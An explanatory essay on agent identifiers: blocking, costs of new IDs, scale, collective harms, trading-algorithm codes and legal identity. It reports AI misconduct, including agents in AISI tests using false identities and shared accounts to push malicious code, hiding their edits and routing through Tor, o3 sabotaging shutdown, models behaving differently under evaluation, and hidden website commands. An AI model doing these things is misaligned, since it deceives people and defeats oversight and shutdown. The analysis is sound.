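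Sending safety identifiers can keep a company from losing access to a model because of one user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a company whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds first receives an error and a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole company loses access to the model. If the company sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead block only the user responsible, and may currently do so for suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar policy for suspected hacking. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may temporarily suspend only the affected user if the organisation sends identifiers, or the whole organisation if it doesn't.

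Vercel runs a gateway that passes companies' requests to various model providers. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway forwards the same safety identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which one serves the request. Vercel doesn't describe any way for one provider's block to take effect at the others.

Unlike an agent ID, a safety identifier identifies a user rather than an instance, and only the model provider receives it. If the Lisbon travel company used one, the hotel would never see it. The travel company also chooses the string, and OpenAI has to trust that it always sends the same one for the same customer. A customer whom OpenAI had blocked could register again with another email address and get a new identifier. OpenAI tells companies to prevent this themselves and warns that they could lose all access after repeated violations.

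OpenAI also has something close to a block on one instance. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for cases where it may have misread the user's instructions before moving sensitive data or deleting something. The system can stop a single conversation, but only when the customer company uses one of several methods that let OpenAI recognise a new request as part of the same conversation. For other requests it monitors, it can only send an alert. The review also runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may have finished deleting files by the time the conversation stops.

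### Coming back under a new ID

Blocking an agent works well when it is malfunctioning, because a faulty agent isn't trying to get back in. Where new IDs are free, a block only briefly interrupts a spammer, who can return under a new one.

Blocking deters a spammer only if a new ID costs more than the misuse earns before the next block:

*C* > *g* × *t*

Here *C* is the cost of a new ID, including any time and trouble, *g* is what the agent earns per hour after its running costs, and *t* is the number of hours before the block takes effect.

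Suppose a spamming agent earns €3 an hour and services take two hours to block it, so each ID brings in €6. If IDs are free, the spammer keeps the full €6 each time and has no reason to stop. At €5 per ID the spammer still makes €1, but at €8 the spammer loses €2 on each. Faster blocking lowers the price needed to deter the spammer. If services took only half an hour, an ID would bring in €1.50, and a price of €2 would be enough.

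This assumes that when one service blocks an ID, the others soon do too. If only one of 40 services blocks it, the spammer can keep earning at the other 39.

Some misuse is too profitable to deter with an ID price that honest users would accept. An agent that can steal €2,000 in its first hour would be worth running even if its ID cost €1,000, which few honest users would pay. A bank would do better to hold large payments from new agents for a day, so that a thief earns nothing before being blocked.

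### What honest newcomers pay

Making new IDs less attractive affects everyone who needs one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that an online community where people can easily change their names can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record.

Van Deursen's slides on *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* describe the underlying game. In each round, players meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. After every round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

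If nobody can change identifiers, players can trust newcomers. Someone who cheats gains 1 extra point, but then loses 2 when the next opponent cheats them as punishment. If players can easily get new identifiers, the cheater returns as a newcomer and escapes the punishment. To deter this, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

With a large population and a tenth of the players changing each round, the formulas in the slides imply that established players need to do this in about 58% of rounds. A newcomer's average score in the first round then falls from 1 to slightly below zero, just low enough to cancel the gain from cheating and starting again. The average over all players falls only from 1 to about 0.95, so the losses fall heavily on newcomers and most players barely notice them. Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other strategy does substantially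 better, according to their conclusion as given in *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007).

A forum could make new agents earn trust by limiting each new ID to five posts a day for its first month. This would slow down spammers, but also a student who had just built a useful agent. A probation period would not work for agents that exist for only a few minutes, because they would never complete it. The forum would instead have to trust new instances based on the good record of their user or deployer.

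### Fees, deposits and limits

An entry fee replaces bad treatment of newcomers with a payment. In Friedman and Resnick's model this can restore full cooperation, because the community can share out the money, whereas cheating a newcomer destroys value. But people differ in what they can afford. In one example from van Deursen's slides, money matters a hundredth as much to a wealthy player as to a poor one. A fee high enough to deter the wealthy player would keep the poor one out. It would also discourage people who only wanted to see whether the service was useful to them.

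A refundable *deposit* burdens honest users less, because they lose only the use of their money for a while. A deposit of €8 per instance would tie up €8 million for the deployer with 1,000,000 instances, which costs €320,000 a year at 4% interest. A deposit of €8 per user would tie up only €400,000, but it would hardly deter someone whose 200 agents can earn €1,200 before the block. Deposits therefore have to grow with the number of agents. Someone must also decide when a user forfeits the deposit, and it shouldn't be anyone who would keep the money.

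Another approach is to limit how many agents each verified person can register and to withdraw all of that person's IDs after a serious offence. The spammer then has to recruit a new person, or *straw user*, to register each new batch of agents. If a straw user charges €50 and each spamming agent still earns €6 before the block, the spammer loses money under a limit of eight agents per person, because eight agents earn only €48.

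| Limit per person | Earnings before the block | Spammer's result after paying the straw user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | €30 | Loses €20 |
| 20 agents | €120 | Gains €70 |
| 200 agents | €1,200 | Gains €1,150 |

A limit of five agents per user would work, but the average user in the earlier example runs 20, so it would stop far more legitimate work than spam. A limit of 20 would be enough if services blocked the spam agents within half an hour, since they would then earn only €30.

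Limits also fail if nobody can connect a new agent to the person behind the old one. As He and colleagues acknowledge, services in China's system see only agents, so they can't ban a person, and that person can register more agents. The central register can cut off all of one person's agents without revealing the person's name, which the researchers call a "pseudonymous kill switch". It may do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, so a forum with a spam problem would have to persuade such an agency to help.

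Friedman and Resnick proposed a system that does not need governments, in which an intermediary gives each person one permanent pseudonym for a particular community without revealing who holds which. Anyone who used an ordinary, replaceable name instead would look untrustworthy. Ford and Strauss, then at MIT, suggested handing out these pseudonyms at parties, because each person has only one body. They argued that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. A user could register any number of agents under one pseudonym and would lose them all if the community banned that pseudonym. But a mistaken ban would also be permanent unless someone could reverse it.

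Requiring a separate hardware security token for each ID makes IDs more expensive to get without checking who anyone is. If each token costs €25, a spammer who earns €6 per ID will give up, but a hobbyist who would have to spend €1,000 to run 40 agents will too. A blocked token may also be resold, leaving an innocent buyer with someone else's record.

An offender can get around all these measures by borrowing an ID that is already in good standing. The lender risks being blocked, so a travel company with thousands of customers would be foolish to lend its ID for €50, but a person who rarely uses agents has much less to lose. Services could look for sudden changes in how an ID is used, such as an agent that booked two trips a year and now sends 10,000 messages, but a careful borrower would increase the volume slowly.

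### Blocking the wrong agent

If reports can get an agent blocked, a competitor has a reason to invent them. A rival of the Lisbon travel company could complain to the company's business partners about floods of requests that never happened. A service can guard against this by demanding the signed requests as evidence, since the rival can't forge the signatures. But the rival could provoke real misconduct by hiding a command on its own website for the company's agents to read. It could also become a customer of the travel company and send spam through its agents, hoping that hotels would block the whole company. This is another reason to block a deployer only as a last resort.

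Honest mistakes may do more harm than malice. As in a canary search, a small error rate can produce many false matches. If an automatic detector caught 95% of the 200 spammers and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the deployer's other instances, about 84% of the agents it flagged would be innocent. Slowing flagged agents down first, and blocking them only after a second check, would be sensible. OpenAI likewise cautions that a flag from its monitoring system means that someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

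An urgent block has to come before any hearing, so users need a quick way to contest it afterwards. They would need to know which actions led to the block, and someone other than the accuser should review those actions. If the appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach every service that copied the block, or the user would have to appeal to each one separately. If an instance lasts only four minutes, an appeal comes too late to save its task, but it can still clear the user's record.

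A customer who believes that OpenAI has wrongly limited access over suspected hacking can ask support to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends. But OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual safety identifier that it has blocked for a high-confidence violation. If the block was a mistake, the company that runs the product could restore the person's access only by giving them a new identifier, and a guilty user would get back in the same way.

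## Whether IDs still work with millions of agents

The deployer with 1,000,000 instances in the blocking example was hypothetical, but some companies and websites already have tens of thousands of agents running, or more than a million registered. An ID scheme that works well for the four sub-agents in the Lisbon trip example might not work at that scale.

### How many agents there are

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives one of the few published counts of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports more than 30,000. Anthropic counted the agents itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators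 monitor such figures.

Some products start many agents for a single task. Arbel and colleagues cite the makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, who say it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If 10,000 people each gave it a demanding task at the same time, a million sub-agents could be running.

The best-known ratio of agents to owners comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined a database that the site had accidentally left open (*Hacking Moltbook*). It contained 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents.

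These figures count registrations, so they don't show how many agents were active. Moltbook didn't limit how quickly anyone could register agents, and it couldn't tell whether an "agent" was a person. A few owners with huge numbers of agents could also account for most of the average. The ratio is better evidence of how many IDs people will create when IDs are free than of how many agents they use.

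Otsuka and colleagues cite an even higher ratio, 144 software identities for every human one, from an analysis of 27 million accounts and credentials that belong to software inside businesses. These belong to ordinary programs as well as AI agents, so the figure mainly shows that businesses already manage far more identities for software than for people.

### Storing and checking the records

Suppose 10 million people each have an agent. Each agent runs as 20 separate instances a day, each instance makes 50 calls to outside services, and each call leaves a record of 500 bytes:

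10,000,000 × 20 × 50 = 10 billion records a day

10 billion × 500 bytes = 5 terabytes a day

This assumes 1,000 calls per agent per day, which is close to what Anthropic's figures imply. Its monitoring systems analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 1,100 a day for each of the 30,000 agents, if both figures cover the same platform. Some decisions may not involve an outside call, so the real number of records could be lower.

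A year of these records would fill about 1,800 terabytes. If storage costs €20 per terabyte per month, keeping the records for a year would cost about €440,000, or four cents per agent. A thousand times as many agents would need a thousand times as much storage, but the cost per agent would stay about the same.

A 500-byte record can hold an identifier, a time, a destination and a signature, but not everything the agent read and wrote. If that text added 20 kilobytes per call, the total would rise to about 200 terabytes a day. A large company could still afford to store it, but it would be keeping the private conversations that users have most reason to want deleted.

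Finding a record takes little longer in a huge register than in a small one. In a sorted list of 10 billion entries, a computer can find any entry in about 34 steps, because each step rules out half of what remains. Searching a whole year of entries would take only about 42 steps. The codes wouldn't run out either. If deployers chose 128-bit codes at random, the chance that any two instances would share one after ten years would be far below one in a trillion.

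Software can also issue the codes automatically. Otsuka and colleagues describe a program called SPIRE, which runs on each server and checks another program's properties, such as the account it runs under, before giving it a short-lived certificate. Thousands of copies of one agent can each get their own certificate without anyone registering them individually. The payments company Block already uses this approach, which works for agents on a company's own servers.

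Checking signatures is probably feasible too. Ten billion checks a day is about 116,000 a second, and one processor core can do about 10,000 a second, so a dozen cores could handle the arithmetic. Fetching keys and checking for revocations would add to the computing load. Otsuka and colleagues say researchers still need to measure the total load for large groups of agents.

### Registers that go out of date

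In this example, deployers issue 200 million new instance codes a day, or 73 billion a year. If each agent runs one instance at a time, only about one in 7,300 of the year's codes refers to an instance that is still running. Software has to mark the others as ended because there are too many for people to mark by hand.

Information about deployers changes more slowly, but an out-of-date entry does more damage. Suppose 5% of deployers close, merge or change their contact details each year without updating the register. After five years, about 23% of the original entries would be out of date. A hotel that found a valid signature in its logs could still write to an abandoned email address.

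Many deployers may not have accurate information to give. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

A single mistake can also make every entry in a register unreliable. Moltbook's open database held a secret token for each of its 1.5 million agents, and anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. Researchers at Wiz could also edit existing posts. *Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how weak verification and poor key management allowed large-scale impersonation and left it unclear who was behind an account. A leak would do less harm if the register stored only public keys, but an intruder who could edit the register could still replace those keys with their own.

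Each sub-agent is linked to the agent that started it, and a longer chain of these links is less likely to stay complete. If each link has a 95% chance of surviving until an investigation, a chain of four links has an 81% chance of being complete, and a chain of ten has a 60% chance. If one agent has started 100 others, losing the link between that agent and its user cuts all 100 off from the user.

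Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder to reconstruct. Otsuka and colleagues point out that if one company's agent delegates to a second company's agent, which delegates to a third's, no standard ensures that investigators can match the three companies' logs. In the same survey, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicated with one another.

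### Not enough investigators

People can examine little of what agents do, as Anthropic's monitoring illustrates. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and another looks for problems afterwards.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions analysed | More than 1 billion in August |
| Decisions blocked | One in 47,000, or about 21,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
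| Cases passed to people | About 50 a week |

People therefore see about one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be enough if nearly all the flagged transcripts are harmless. This is plausible, since Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic rarely sees misconduct by individual agents. The figures don't show whether only 50 cases a week deserve attention or whether the staff have time for only 50. Anthropic also has the advantage of investigating its own agents on its own platform, whereas a police force would first have to obtain the logs from several companies.

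IDs would reduce the number of investigators such a force needs, but growth in the number of agents could cancel that reduction. Suppose one in every 100,000 agents causes a serious incident each day. With 10 million agents, there would be 36,500 incidents a year. If IDs cut tracing time from 40 hours to four per incident, as in the earlier phone scam example, and each investigator works 2,000 hours a year, the force would need 730 investigators without IDs and 73 with them. If the number of agents then grew to 100 million, the force would need 730 investigators even with IDs.

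Investigators could save more time by grouping related cases. If the 36,500 incidents came from 500 faulty versions and criminal groups, the force might need only 500 full investigations. System codes and user codes let a computer do much of the grouping, which may matter more at this scale than identifying any one instance. Grouping works better for software faults than for unconnected criminals, and it can make two different faults in one version look like the same fault.

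AI could also do more of the work. But the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation found their AI helpers often unreliable, so a person would still have to check any finding that could lead to a penalty. Reid and colleagues warn that people overseeing interacting agents can become overloaded before anyone intervenes.

### When no single agent is to blame

More investigators would not help with diffuse causation, in which the harm comes only from many agents' combined actions. Suppose the Lisbon hotel's booking service can answer 3,000 requests a minute and lets each identified agent send up to 60. A newspaper recommends the hotel, and 5,000 agents each send one request a minute. Each agent is far below its limit, and blocking any one of them would make no noticeable difference, but the service fails. If the agents then try again every few seconds, they keep it from recovering.

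Agents can move a price together in much the same way. Suppose 2,000 people each tell an agent to sell their shares in a company if the price drops by 2% in an hour. After an ordinary dip of 2%, all the agents sell at once and push the price down much further. Each instruction was reasonable, and no agent needed to communicate with another. Agents built on the same model may also react similarly to the same news, even if their instructions differ.

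In both cases, complete IDs would let an investigator list the participants but not identify an offender. The attack on Hugging Face was different because each of the roughly 700 agents had joined in something plainly forbidden. Reid and colleagues expect failures that involve whole populations of agents to appear mainly on the open internet, where no central authority governs all the agents.

### What a list of participants is good for

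The hotel could first use the list to count the people behind the agents. The 5,000 agents might belong to 5,000 users, but at Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, they would belong to only 57. A limit on each user would then solve the problem without affecting anyone else.

The hotel could also look for something the agents had in common:

| System code | Share of agents in the overload | Share of agents on a normal day |
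|---|---|---|
| `booker1` | 70% | 10% |
| All others | 30% | 90% |

The travel company's system is seven times as common during the overload as it usually is. Its latest version may repeat failed requests too quickly, or the company may have emailed the newspaper article to its customers, in which case its software is working properly. The list shows engineers where to look first, but they would need the company's logs to decide between these explanations.

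Even if no one is to blame, the deployers may be able to prevent a repeat. If 12 deployers run all 5,000 agents, the hotel has only 12 companies to contact, and they could agree to make each agent wait a random time before retrying a request. If the retries were spread over ten minutes, one from every agent would add only 500 requests a minute. The hotel could then use the IDs in its logs to check that each company had made the change.

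This works only if most of the agents have IDs. If 4,000 more agents took part without IDs, the figures in the table could point to the wrong system, because those agents may run different software.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial regulators have the most experience with harm that many automated systems cause together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes, already down for the day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint report on the crash on 30 September, nearly five months later.

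According to that report, a large investor had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

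The day was hard to reconstruct partly because shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record tracked a customer's order through all of them. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build one, called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

The futures traded on a single exchange, whose records distinguished one account from another. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records in *The Flash Crash* (2017) to sort 15,422 accounts by how they traded. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The account records thus helped rule out one explanation for the crash, that the fastest traders had suddenly changed their behavior.

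Account records did not quickly expose deliberate misconduct. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market on that day and others. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Experts disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. The exchange had records of his orders all along, but investigators still had to notice the pattern and prove his intent.

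### Identifiers for trading algorithms

The EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, require trading venues to keep details of every order for five years, including orders that a trader later changed or cancelled. Each record has codes for the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm that carried it out. The trading firm chooses the algorithm's code, which must be unique to that program or strategy, and can't reuse it for another. The fastest traders must also keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, so regulators can put orders from different firms in sequence.

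In February 2025, India's market regulator issued a rule requiring retail investors' algorithmic orders to carry an identifier provided by the exchange. The rule took full effect in April 2026. The exchange must be able to use an algorithm's ID to stop all of its orders without blocking other algorithms. Investors whose own software sends no more than ten orders a second don't have to register it. Their orders carry a generic code, which by itself can't distinguish one small investor from another.

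| | EU trading rules | India's retail rule | Proposed agent IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the code | The trading firm | The exchange | Usually the deployer |
| What the code refers to | A program or strategy | A registered algorithm, or small users as a group | One instance |
| Who checks that it is there | The trading venue | The broker and the exchange | Any service that chooses to |

These systems are good evidence that companies can attach identifiers to a very large number of automated actions and keep the records for years. It is much less clear whether the identifiers have shortened investigations. Finding out would require comparing similar cases from before and after the rules took effect, and no such comparison is well known.

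A later crash suggests that identifying the source may not be the slowest part of an investigation. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made a typing error, and the bank's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices briefly plunged. Citigroup noticed the error itself, rather than being traced through algorithm codes, and acknowledged it the same day. British regulators did not fine the bank until May 2024, because they had to establish why its controls had failed and what penalty it deserved, and an identifier could not have settled either question.

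### How AI agents differ

An order can reach an exchange only through a member firm, in a format the exchange sets, and the exchange can reject it if the code is missing. AI agents face no similar check across the millions of websites they might visit. A financial regulator can also demand records from every firm and venue it supervises, but no authority supervises hotels, shops and discussion forums together, so nobody can combine their logs after an overload.

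A trading algorithm may run for months and does one kind of work, so a useful history can build up under its identification code, and regulators can ask the firm to explain the strategy behind it. Two instances of one AI system may have little in common, and each may run for only minutes, so a program-level code like the EU's would reveal less about an AI agent.

The number of responsible people also differs, because firms that trade directly on an exchange are professionals with compliance staff, whereas anyone can start an AI agent. India's rule covers a similar population of ordinary people running their own software, and even there the regulator relies on brokers to know each customer.

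The trading rules are therefore the best guide where AI agents must also go through a regulated company, such as a bank, a card network or a telephone operator. Such a company could require an ID on every payment or call, keep records in a standard form and stop one agent's activity. A small hotel with a public booking page has none of the powers that make the exchange's codes work.

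## Whether IDs still work with more capable agents

A trading algorithm sends its orders through the one route its programmers built, so the exchange can rely on seeing its ID. A more capable AI agent can look for another route when the intended one fails, and it may find one where nobody attaches an ID.

That possibility raises the questions of whether the ID would stay attached to everything the agent did and whether the person or company it leads to would be the right one to hold responsible. A scheme could do well on only one of these. For example, a flawless ID might lead the hotel to a customer who didn't know what the agent was doing and had no way to stop it.

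### Four ways to lose track of an agent

Suppose the hotel sub-agent `c02` is much more capable than before and can't get a room through the booking page. The table lists four things it might do next.

| What `c02` does | What is lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the hotel through a channel where nobody attaches an ID, such as email | The link to `c02`, and the option of blocking it by its code | The sender's address, and the travel company's own records |
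| Uses someone else's account | The link to `c02`, and the accuracy of the hotel's records, which now name an innocent person | Logs of where the connection came from, and the account holder's denial |
| Poses as a person | The hotel's reason to ask for an ID, and its limits on automated visitors | The checks the hotel applies to people, and differences in behaviour |
| Runs where no deployer controls it | Anyone who can both revoke the ID and stop the agent | The owner of the computer it runs on, and each service's own block |

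An agent that uses someone else's account leaves the hotel worse off than an agent that shows no ID, because the evidence implicates the wrong party. A stolen signing key causes the same problem.

The deployer's loss of control is the most serious of the four cases if the agent is doing damage. In the other three, the travel company can stop `c02` once it learns what is happening. Here, even a correct ID only identifies a company that can no longer switch the agent off. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop can still stop it by shutting the laptop down.

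Investigators would usually still have some evidence to follow. Chocron and colleagues point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same traces. But following those traces is slow, and IDs are supposed to make it faster.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents hide behind false identities and share accounts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at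 real people.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get a public open-source project to accept malicious code. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

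One agent also left public messages in which it offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. A single agent could therefore have several names and share them with other agents.

An ID attached to the agent's connection might have reached GitHub, which hosts the project, but the maintainer would have seen only the account names unless GitHub displayed the ID next to them. The project escaped harm because a person read the code and distrusted it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

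The figures are a poor guide to how often agents behave like this. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, although other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and its technical report, as quoted by Willison, calls it "uncertain" whether the agents knew the people were real.

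The incident is good evidence that agents can adopt false identities without anyone asking them to. It provides no evidence that they can escape their deployer's control, because no agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its systems.

### Attaching the ID where the agent can't reach it

A gateway that signs all of the travel company's outgoing traffic could deal with two of the four cases. A request from `c02` would carry its code even if the agent logged in with somebody else's account or imitated a human guest.

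This works only for traffic that the gateway can label. AISI's agent sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where connections come from. A gateway couldn't add an ID that the final website could read, so it would have to block the connection. The travel company would also have to block every other channel it couldn't label, and its agents might lose tools they need for legitimate work.

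AISI plans finer controls on which parts of the internet agents can reach during its hacking tests, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Such controls would also make labels more trustworthy, because agents would have fewer ways to leave the network without one.

An agent that is better at finding flaws in other people's systems will probably also be better at breaking into the gateway, as OpenAI's agents broke into their package server. The travel company could keep the gateway simple and compare the gateway's log with one kept by its internet provider. If the provider's log showed a visit to the hotel that was missing from the gateway's log, the company would know that something had bypassed the gateway, though perhaps only after the visit.

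And a gateway can do nothing about an agent that is running somewhere else.

### Treating a missing ID as a warning

Services could instead be suspicious of any agent without an ID. How useful this is depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a service, 100 of them are harmful, and none of the harmful ones shows an ID. If few of the 9,900 honest agents have IDs, most of the agents under suspicion will be honest.

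| Honest agents with an ID | Honest agents without an ID | Chance that an agent without an ID is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 990 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

Few agents have IDs today, so a missing ID is almost no reason for suspicion. It becomes a strong warning sign only when nearly every honest agent has an ID.

Human visitors weaken the warning again. If 90,000 people also visit and the service can't distinguish them from agents, only about 0.1% of visitors without an ID will be harmful agents, even if 99% of honest agents have one. An agent that uses a borrowed ID will raise no warning.

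The warning is much more useful where no people should be connecting. Every connection from the travel company's agent servers should have an ID, so its staff could investigate any that didn't. AISI discovered its incident in a similar way, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor. The agent had exposed itself by trying to get around one restriction. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier.

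A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses would do so voluntarily. Checking costs money and may turn customers away, and a business that never asked who it was dealing with is harder to blame. Some businesses take part in the crime themselves. Some victims never get the chance to check, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle.

Arbel and colleagues would legally require agents to present credentials before taking economically significant actions. Businesses would have to verify those credentials or risk sharing liability for any resulting harm. This would give businesses a reason to refuse an agent without an ID, rather than treat the missing ID only as a warning. But people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent that successfully posed as a person would avoid them too. The proposal includes penalties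 for false credentials, though authorities would have to catch the agent before imposing them.

### Relying on the agents that comply

Many harmful agents won't be trying to hide. The original Lisbon sub-agent was stuck in a loop, and an ID would have helped the hotel even if a more capable agent could easily have avoided having one. IDs on honest agents also make dishonest ones easier to find, because investigators can rule out the identified agents and focus on the rest.

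This is a good reason to have IDs, but a high compliance rate may overstate how much of the harm they cover. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 incidents the agent has an ID and the average loss is €500, while in the other 10 the agent evades identification and the average loss is €1 million. IDs would then cover 99% of the incidents but less than 5% of the losses.

The same agent can also comply at some times and not at others. AISI reported nothing unsanctioned in 34 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5, but in other runs the model went far beyond its limits. An agent could show its ID for weeks and then stop when it met an obstacle. Investigators could still use the earlier records to learn which agent had disappeared and what it had been working on.

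Newer models might comply more reliably. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because of a fault in a test environment. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real and continued. Mythos 5 also noticed, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, a research prototype, stopped after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far.

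Three incidents can't establish a trend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If they behaved better because they knew, their behaviour would be weak evidence that they would keep showing an ID when nobody was testing them.

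### Thin and thick identity

Even an ID that stays attached to its agent might name someone who could not have prevented the harm. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, divides the problem of identifying agents into two parts. *Thin identity* links each of an agent's actions to a human who can be held accountable for it. *Thick identity* identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The agent IDs in most current proposals provide thin identity at best.

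Even thin identity is difficult, because the aim is to find the people best able to control the agent, and the register may list someone else. In the Lisbon example, the register lists the customer as the user, but only the travel company could have fixed the loop.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will also be insufficient, however accurate it becomes. Even a careful person who is within a court's reach and can afford to pay damages may be unable to predict what a capable agent will do. The agent's goals come from its training, the deployer's instructions, the user's request and what it encounters while working, and nobody fully controls how these combine. The person could check every decision, but that would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

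They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee committed murder, but not the employee. Walmart should pay if it ordered the crime or ignored obvious warnings. But it usually can't know what its employees intend, whereas the employee can choose not to commit the murder. They say the law should likewise be able to penalise an AI agent directly, by taking away money or permissions that it needs for its goals.

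The penalty would have to reach the agent that broke the rule. Suppose breaking a rule would bring an agent a benefit worth €100, and the authorities catch half of all violations and impose a €400 penalty for each. The expected penalty is €200, which is more than the benefit. If only one penalty in ten falls on the agent that broke the rule, its expected penalty drops to €20, well below the benefit.

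Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show what counts as the right agent. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents.

Suppose instead that each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, or transfer her own property to Betty so that no court can seize it. Punishing only one twin is useless, so the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The number of agents to count therefore depends on how their goals fit together, not on how many bodies there are.

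An instance ID doesn't record whether an agent's goal is specific to that instance. If instance `c02` is pursuing a goal of its own, revoking its ID might count as a penalty. But if its goal is only that somebody books a room, replacing it with another instance, `e58`, is no penalty, because `e58` can still book the room.

Experiments give only a hint of what AI systems treat as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Some models may therefore treat the survival of a copy as partly their own. But o3 resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Results that depend so much on wording are an unreliable basis for deciding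 whom to punish.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *Algorithmic Corporation* or *A-corp*, rather than trying to work out each agent's goals. The A-corp would give AI systems a reason to sort themselves into stable groups. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

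Suppose the Lisbon customer sets up an A-corp to arrange their travel:

1. The customer gives the A-corp's private key to the main agent, which then manages its money.
2. The main agent issues the hotel sub-agent a limited token, which allows it to spend up to €900 on a room until Friday.
3. The sub-agent shows the token when it books.
4. The hotel checks the token against a national register of A-corps, their public keys and the permissions that go with them.
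5. If the token is valid, the booking binds the A-corp. If the sub-agent tries to spend €2,000, the check fails.

An action would legally be the A-corp's if and only if it carried a valid certificate, and the A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. The scheme would provide thin identity because the hotel could sue the A-corp and trace it to the customer without needing to know how many AI systems were involved.

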